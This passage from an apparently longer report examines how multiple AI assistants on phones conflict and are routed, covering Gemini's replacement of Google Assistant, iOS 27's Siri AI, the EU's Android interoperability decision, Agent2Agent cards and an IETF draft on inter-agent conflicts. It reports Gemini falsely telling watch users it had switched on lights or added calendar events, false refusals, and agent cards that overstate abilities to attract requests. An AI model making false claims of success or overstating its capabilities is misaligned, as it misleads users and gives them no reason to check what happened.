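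A large company could run this test, but a full version would need twice as many runs, because B may harm A's tasks without A harming B's and each direction has to be tested separately. With 190 comparisons, a 5% risk of a false alarm in each would also produce nine or ten false alarms even if no tools interacted. Keeping the overall risk at 5% would take about 500 runs per condition. The results might no longer hold after an update to the model or any of the tools.

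Yan and colleagues reduced the number of runs by testing each pair of skills only once per model in each condition. Single runs were enough to estimate the average effect across hundreds of pairs, but a user can't determine from them whether two particular skills conflict.

For tasks that need tool A, engineers could also install A with a random half of the other 19 tools, so that every run provides evidence about all 19. About 400 runs for each tool, or 8,000 in total, would show how each tool affects every other on average. But an average can hide a conflict that appears only when some third tool is present or absent.

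A program can find many faults without running an agent. It can compare all the tool names on a device almost instantly and get the same answer every time. The Model Context Protocol's official Python library already checks the length and characters of tool names (*tool_name_validation*), and a client could check for duplicates just as easily. A program can also check permissions, as with Mara's alarms. If each tool declares what it reads and changes, a program can find two tools that keep separate records of the same alarm or the same branch. This last check requires accurate and complete declarations, which few tools may have today.

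These checks wouldn't find two skills that do the same job under different names. For those, a filter can reduce the number of pairs to test, as it did for telephone features. If about a quarter of 20 installed skills have a counterpart that does the same job, roughly five pairs need testing, which takes about 1,000 runs for the combinations instead of 38,000. Comparing descriptions isn't enough to find those pairs. Yan and colleagues found that skills with similar descriptions often did different jobs, so they had a model read both skills in full. Even a perfect filter would miss skills that affect each other merely by being present, so the complete set of tools still needs an occasional test on real tasks.

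## Rival assistants on one phone and routing between agents, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, Google replaced Google Assistant on Android phones with Gemini, which is built around a language model. Google Assistant had set alarms and timers for about a decade. Gemini took requests on the same phones and for the same apps, so users could compare the two assistants.

### From Assistant to Gemini

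When Gemini arrived on phones in early 2024, it lacked several of Assistant's functions. 9to5Google's *Lack of Assistant features, more on Google’s list* reproduces Google's own list of these, which included reminders, live interpreting, most music services and routines (sets of actions that one phrase or event starts). Routines attached to alarms in the Clock app stopped working. Google told people who wanted a reminder to switch back to Assistant, so phone owners had to route requests between the two assistants themselves, with the help of a support page.

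Google's Jack Krawczyk listed calendar, reminders and routines among the things to fix as soon as possible, and called refusals the "top priority". He didn't specify which refusals he meant, and some would have been accurate. In February 2024, Gemini could truthfully reply that it couldn't set a reminder, but that reply became a false refusal once Google added the function. This is a good reason not to let a model learn its abilities from old text about itself.

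In August 2026, Google began emailing users that it would remove Assistant from phones from 4 September. *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini* (Simons, 2026) and *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android* (Li, 2026) reported that by the end of that month the option to switch back was disappearing. Owners could no longer fall back on Assistant when Gemini couldn't handle a request.

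*Pixel Owners Vent Over Forced Switch From Google Assistant to Gemini* (Kellen, 2026) describes users whose home routines no longer ran and one who got opposite answers to the same question. Kellen couldn't get Gemini to navigate to his mother's house by voice, even after spelling her name. Other owners had no trouble, and one felt lucky. People with a working assistant rarely start a thread about it, so these reports show what kinds of fault occur but not how common they are.

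### "Action failed"

The clearest of these faults involved alarms. In the first half of 2026, some people asked Gemini to set an alarm or timer and saw a red circle with a white cross, the words "Action failed" and a suggestion to try the Clock app. When they opened the Clock app, the alarm was there. PhoneArena's *Why some Pixel and Android users are experiencing alarm/timer confusion* gives this explanation:

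1. Gemini sends the request to the Clock app.
2. The Clock app sets the alarm.
3. Gemini waits for the Clock app to confirm this, but no confirmation arrives in time.
4. Gemini stops waiting and displays an error.

This false report can occur without any mistake by the language model. The software treated the lack of a reply as failure, but a reply can be missing for at least three reasons: the request never reached the Clock app, the app couldn't carry it out, or the app carried it out and its confirmation came late.

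A little arithmetic shows how misleading the error can be. Let f be the share of requests that fail, and l the share of successful requests whose confirmation is late. If failed requests also produce silence, then

P(alarm set | no confirmation) = (1 − f)l / ((1 − f)l + f)

Suppose f is 1% and l is 5%, which are invented figures. "Action failed" would then be wrong about 83% of the times it appeared. Making the Clock app more reliable would raise that percentage, because nearly all the remaining silences would come from late confirmations.

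Gemini could have read the list of alarms before reporting on it, since "Show my alarms" is one of the example requests on Google's help page for Gemini. Failing that, it could have told the user that the outcome was unknown. A user who believes the error will probably ask again, which does little harm if it sets a second timer but would be harmful if it made a second payment. Software for riskier actions can attach an identifier to each request so that the receiving app can detect a repeat.

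PhoneArena later reported that Google had acknowledged a "known issue" and suggested turning the Gemini Apps Activity setting off and on again as a workaround. This resynchronises the app for some people but doesn't fix the fault, and Google doesn't appear to have announced a fix since.

The opposite error appeared on smartwatches. *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* (McNeal, 2026) describes dozens of people who asked Gemini on their watches to control lights, air conditioning or a vacuum cleaner. Gemini told them it had done so, but nothing happened. The same requests apparently worked through a phone or a speaker, and the Google Home app worked on the watch, so whether Gemini could control the home depended on the device. PhoneArena's writer had a similar problem with calendar events, which Gemini said it had added though the calendar stayed empty. A false report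 of success is usually more dangerous than a false report of failure because it gives people no reason to check.

Other faults in 2026 fit the categories used for Mara's phone. In March, Gemini on Google's home devices could get confused about its own capabilities and refuse to give straightforward answers, according to Android Authority's *Google swears that fixes are on the way for these Home glitches* (2026). In July, Gemini replied to messages that people had asked it to broadcast to other rooms, according to Android Authority's *Google is fixing a frustrating Gemini bug affecting Google Home Broadcasts* (2026), so the requests had reached the right assistant but the wrong function.

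Some of these failures had causes other than the language model. For several days in August, some Google speakers and displays ignored requests for alarms at times like 8:30, though a few users found that exact hours worked. Keverenge (2026), in *Google Home made users say the weirdest thing to set an alarm*, reports that the fault affected both Assistant and Gemini, so it presumably lay in something they shared. Google fixed the fault. Keverenge (2026), in *Google is working to fix two more frustrating Home bugs*, reports that a month later some routines attached to alarms either failed to run or opened Assistant's settings instead of the routine editor. Google gave no cause, but the link between alarms and routines had already broken once, when Gemini arrived in 2024.

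PhoneArena's writer suggests a single assistant that uses Google Assistant's proven software for alarms, timers and calendar events, and Gemini for open-ended questions. This would probably have avoided the alarm fault. It would also need a router to separate the two kinds of request, and some requests, such as "wake me early enough for the flight in my email", belong to both kinds.

### How iOS 27 divides requests

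Apple rebuilt Siri around language models and released it as Siri AI with iOS 27 in September 2026. ChatGPT is available beside it. *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026) describes the June test version, in which requests in the Siri app go to Siri AI by default. To ask ChatGPT instead, the user holds down the text field, taps "Ask…" and chooses ChatGPT from a menu.

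Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, explains why someone might want both Siri AI and ChatGPT. Siri AI can read and act on the apps people use every day, and it has information about them that no rival can match. But he finds its models inferior to the competition and would use it instead of ChatGPT only for simple questions. The assistant with the better model therefore has less access to the phone, and the user has to choose between them for each request. The choice is easy for setting an alarm or writing an essay, but harder for planning a week of training and putting it in the calendar.

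Code in iOS 27 points to another way of dividing the work. TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri* (2026) covers a demonstration by a reverse engineer known as pdfu, who found two unreleased systems:

- One lets an outside model, such as Anthropic's Claude, work as an extension of Siri, much as ChatGPT does.
- The other, which has a wider scope, lets an outside model replace the one on Apple's servers. Siri still presents the answers in its own voice or on its own screen.

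In the demonstration, pdfu asked Siri to have Claude create a reminder. Claude interpreted the request, but Siri created the reminder because that required access to one of Apple's apps. In the second system, the outside model also processes a task, then hands it to Siri to carry out. Claude completed one job itself, making a CSV file (a simple kind of table), which Siri AI couldn't do.

This arrangement resembles the planner and executor that Cheng and colleagues tested, except that different companies would supply the two parts. It is useful for alarms because the same software stops the alarm whichever model interprets "stop the alarm", so there is one record of alarms and one place to check permissions. But the outside model still needs an accurate list of what Siri can do on that phone. Without one, it could promise an action that Siri then fails to carry out, and the user would hear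 the promise and the failure from the same voice.

Apple hadn't confirmed any of this by mid-September, and users couldn't turn it on. In June, Pritchard (2026) noted in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* that Apple's announcement didn't include the rumoured support for other chatbots. Apple has continued to extend its own assistant, adding more Siri AI tools in the 27.2 updates of 26 October (Washenko, 2026, *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates*).

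Evidence of how well Siri AI recognises its limits is still largely anecdotal. The technology writer David Pogue tried 125 requests and was impressed, according to Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*. A list of successful requests is helpful to a new user, but measuring self-knowledge also requires impossible ones, as in the paired tasks of Liu and colleagues. Years of Siri's failures had taught Christoffel to ask it only for reminders, timers, music and messages. When users choose which assistant to ask, their beliefs about what each one can do can also be out of date.

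### What rivals will be able to do on Android

On 16 July 2026, the European Commission told Google to give competing assistants the same access to Android that Gemini has. The decision is legally binding and applies the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places special duties on the largest platforms. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, counts twelve functions in it, but the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists eleven:

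| Purpose | Function | What a rival assistant gets | Google may require certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Long press of the home button | A way to open over the current screen | No |
| | Always-on wake word | A spoken name that works with the screen off | No |
| Context | Central access to apps' data | Data on the phone that apps and the user choose to share | Yes |
| | Context-aware intelligence | The means to make suggestions before anyone asks | Yes |
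| | Ambient data | Live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Structured integration | App functions such as "send a message" | Yes |
| | Screen automation | Control of an app in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| | System integration | Settings such as brightness and Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | Models already on the phone | Use of models such as Google's Gemini Nano | No |
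| | The rival's own models | The same hardware and conditions as Google's models | No |
| | Background execution | Time to work while the owner does something else | No |

The extra item in the legal analysis seems to be integration with Google's own services, which was a separate function in the April draft. Wolters Kluwer treats that function as having been renamed "access to resources". But in the Commission's list, "access to resources" is the heading for the last three functions, and access to Google's apps falls under structured integration. This report therefore uses a count of eleven.

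The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says users will start to benefit "as of July 2027", but the Commission's fuller account gives the binding deadline as the release of Android 18, and 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time, which must be possible in Android 19, by 1 August 2028.

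Assistants need certification for the functions that matter most for acting on a phone. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start taking applications. Each assessment must finish within four weeks. Both Google and independent bodies can certify assistants. Wolters Kluwer is sceptical because Google approves those bodies and can revoke a certificate, and because conditions such as being "adequately hardened" against the risks of AI agents are hard to test. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could harm users.

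There is a reasonable case for some such check, because screen automation lets an assistant operate other apps much as a person would. Google at first restricted Gemini's version to selected food, grocery and ride apps on a few phones, and told users to supervise it closely. But the conditions Wolters Kluwer quotes concern an assistant's reasoning, its security and its developer's reputation, not whether the assistant is right about what it can do. A suspension would also change an assistant's abilities overnight, so any description of them written the day before would be wrong.

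For Mara, this would mean that B could obtain structured integration and call the functions that apps choose to offer. The Google apps that the Commission names are Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone. Google's Clock isn't among them, so B might gain access to her email and calendar but still depend on the clock app's maker to let it dismiss an alarm. According to an older version of Google's help page, Google's Clock had priority over any other clock app, and Gemini could only set alarms and timers in other companies' clocks, which is the same limitation B has.

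Equal access should reduce false acceptances caused by missing permissions. It will also let two assistants carry out more of the same requests, and the Commission's account contains no rule for which one acts. Under that account, the user mostly chooses by pressing a button or saying an assistant's name, and Google can't reserve either method for the default assistant.

That works when the user starts the conversation, but context-aware intelligence is meant to work without being asked. Suppose Mara's flight is cancelled and both assistants have permission to read her email and act in the background. Each could correctly rebook her, leaving her with two seats. A wake word doesn't help because she made no request. Someone would have to add a shared record of tasks in progress or a rule that only one assistant may change a booking.

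### Routing by description

When a user doesn't name an assistant, a router has to choose one, usually based on descriptions written by the agents' makers. The Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents that Google introduced in 2025, calls this description an agent card. The card is a small structured file with the agent's name, its address and a list of skills with descriptions and examples. A router collects the cards, compares them with the request and forwards the request to the agent that matches best.

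The router can do this without access to the agents' code, which makes the method attractive to rival companies but is also the method's weakness. Suppose people make 100 requests about alarms, 60 to set one and 40 to change or stop one. Agent A can handle all of them, but agent B can only set alarms. The router divides requests evenly when both agents' cards fit.

| | Requests sent to A | Requests sent to B | Requests completed |
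|---|---|---|---|
| B's card: "sets alarms" | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| B's card: "manages alarms" | 50 | 50 | 80 |

B gains 20 requests by overstating its abilities, but it fails all of them. The overstatement may still benefit B's maker if the maker earns money or data from each request B receives. An agent whose card understates its abilities misses out on work it could do.

Accurate cards wouldn't be enough to make the router accurate. When Liu, Chen and Zhang had agents select skills from a large collection, the agents missed about a quarter of the ones they needed. A phone's router will have far fewer assistants to choose from, which makes routing easier in that respect. But makers could rewrite their assistants' descriptions to win more traffic, which doesn't happen in such a test. Two makers may also use the same word for different abilities, a problem familiar from tools that share a name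 under the Model Context Protocol.

Asking the agents directly is a poor substitute, because models were bad at predicting their own tool use in the tests by Li, Yue and colleagues.

Cards also go out of date. In June 2026, some people couldn't place phone calls with Gemini, on their phones or in their cars, until Google released an updated app, according to 9to5Google's *Google rolling out fix for Gemini after it couldn’t make calls*. A card listing calls among Gemini's skills would have been wrong for the affected phones during the fault. The same assistant would also have needed different entries for a phone and for the watches that couldn't control lights. A single card per agent can't record these differences, so the router needs the permissions and working functions on the particular device, which is the "setting" in can(agent, request, setting).

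The router could instead learn from results. It could record that B fails 20 of 20 requests to change or stop an alarm, and no longer send it such requests. This seems better than trusting the card, provided the results are accurate. A router that relied on the "Action failed" message would have stopped sending alarm requests to an assistant that was setting the alarms, and one that relied on the watches' reports would have kept sending them requests for lights. Where possible, the router should check the clock app or the lamp.

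### Remedies from network management

Telephone companies now face a version of this problem with AI agents. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, June 2026) describes how agents that run a communications network can work against each other. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft is intended to be informational rather than a standard, and it expires on 12 December 2026. It reports no experiments but is useful as an overview of conflicts and remedies, written by people from Huawei, the University of Oulu and the testing company Viavi.

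The draft separates five kinds of conflict. Demands can contradict each other, such as a maximum of 5 megabits per second and a minimum of 8 on the same radio cell. Goals can also compete without being clearly incompatible, such as more capacity and lower cost. Two actions on the same equipment may give different results depending on their order. Two actions on different equipment can also interfere, as when one agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage and a power-saving function undoes the benefit. Finally, an agent's plan may conflict with a fixed rule or setting, in which case there is no other agent to negotiate with.

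Janz and colleagues think whether the conflict is visible in the plans matters more for choosing a remedy. In their worked example, an operator enlarges a slice, a reserved share of a mobile network. One function quickly takes radio capacity from a neighbouring slice, another takes seconds to minutes to adjust the routes, and a third is already admitting more users. Although each function is correct, the neighbouring slice briefly misses its targets, and checking each request on its own would reveal nothing wrong.

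The draft lists ten families of remedy, from the most centrally controlled to the least, with rehearsal on a simulation placed at the end:

| Family | How it settles a conflict |
|---|---|
| Imperative arbitration | A coordinator decides by priority, by dividing resources or by making agents take turns |
| Utility reconciliation | A program scores the joint options and picks the highest total |
| Markets | Agents bid, and prices allocate what is scarce |
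| Negotiation | Agents trade offers until all can accept one |
| Argumentation | Agents give reasons, and a model works out which reasons defeat which |
| Distributed constraint optimisation | The agents' choices become variables, and a program finds the joint assignment with the lowest cost |
| Normative regulation | Permissions, duties and prohibitions rule some actions out beforehand |
| Social choice | Agents of equal standing vote |
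| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Agents learn from experience to coordinate |
| Digital-twin exploration | Operators rehearse actions on a simulation and carry out only those that pass |

The builders of telephone feature managers and negotiating agents would recognize several of these, and the draft describes its problem as an old one in telecommunications. The rehearsals serve roughly the same purpose for a network as Marples and Magill's manager did for a call.

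According to the draft, no single family of methods is enough. It recommends rules that limit what agents may do, a way to choose among the permitted actions, a trial run before any action takes effect, and a rollback to the last good configuration if the result is bad. For a first version, it suggests arbitration, scores, negotiation and rules.

A phone could adopt parts of this easily. Its permissions already limit what assistants can do, and it could make them take turns when changing the same booking or alarm. Rehearsing actions in a simulation is harder. A simulated clock is easy to build, but a simulation can't show whether Mara's sister will mind getting the same message twice. Once an assistant has sent that message, the phone can't undo it by restoring the last good configuration.

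### One router or a choice among equals

The draft favours authority in one place. It describes peer agents that independently change the same equipment as the hardest arrangement to coordinate, and by default would put each agent inside a management domain, the unit that holds the official record of the network and enforces its rules. The reason is mostly practical, since much of the overhead of coordination comes from moving information, and deciding where the information already is reduces that.

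This argument applies well to a phone. The operating system has the permissions, the list of alarms and the state of every app. A single router in the operating system could detect that both assistants are about to rebook the same flight, which neither can detect alone. Apple's unreleased design is similar in that several models interpret requests but only Siri carries out actions on the device.

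A network domain generally has one owner with one set of goals, but a phone's operating system belongs to a company that also competes in assistants. If Google ran the router, it could send profitable requests to Gemini and difficult ones elsewhere, and describe every such decision as a judgment about quality. The Commission's decision rests on this kind of concern. By its account, voice commands and actions in other apps were almost exclusively available to Gemini. Having a single route also creates a single point of failure. When Gemini couldn't place calls, a phone owner with a second fully equipped assistant could have asked that one instead.

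Letting the user choose among equal assistants has an advantage, because she knows why she is asking and which one she trusts with the request, and no description can supply that. Mara may want B to handle her email even if A would score slightly better. But she can't see the permissions, and a menu of five assistants doesn't show which of them can stop an alarm. People with two assistants on a speaker sometimes forgot which one they had used, and adding more assistants won't make that easier to remember.

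How much coordination a phone needs probably depends on the request. Janz and colleagues summarise research on markets for AI services which found that decentralised choice works as well as a fully informed planner when the services depend on each other in simple, branching ways, but can break down when the dependencies become tangled. The research concerns prices, so it applies only loosely to phones. "Stop the alarm" involves one app and one action, so Mara can pick an assistant for it herself. A trip that involves her calendar, her bank and three assistants probably needs more coordination.

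The two positions conflict less if choosing an assistant is kept separate from coordinating the assistants. Mara, or a router that she selects, could decide which assistant receives a request. The operating system would then check what that assistant is allowed to do at that moment, make the others wait while it changes something, and record from the app itself whether the change happened. It could also inform B that A can stop the alarm, using the same terms for every assistant, so that B could offer the kind of agent transfer that Amazon designed for speakers.

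Google would still control that layer on Android and could favour Gemini in it. But a false entry in a permissions table is much easier for a rival or regulator to prove than a biased judgment about which assistant would give the better answer.
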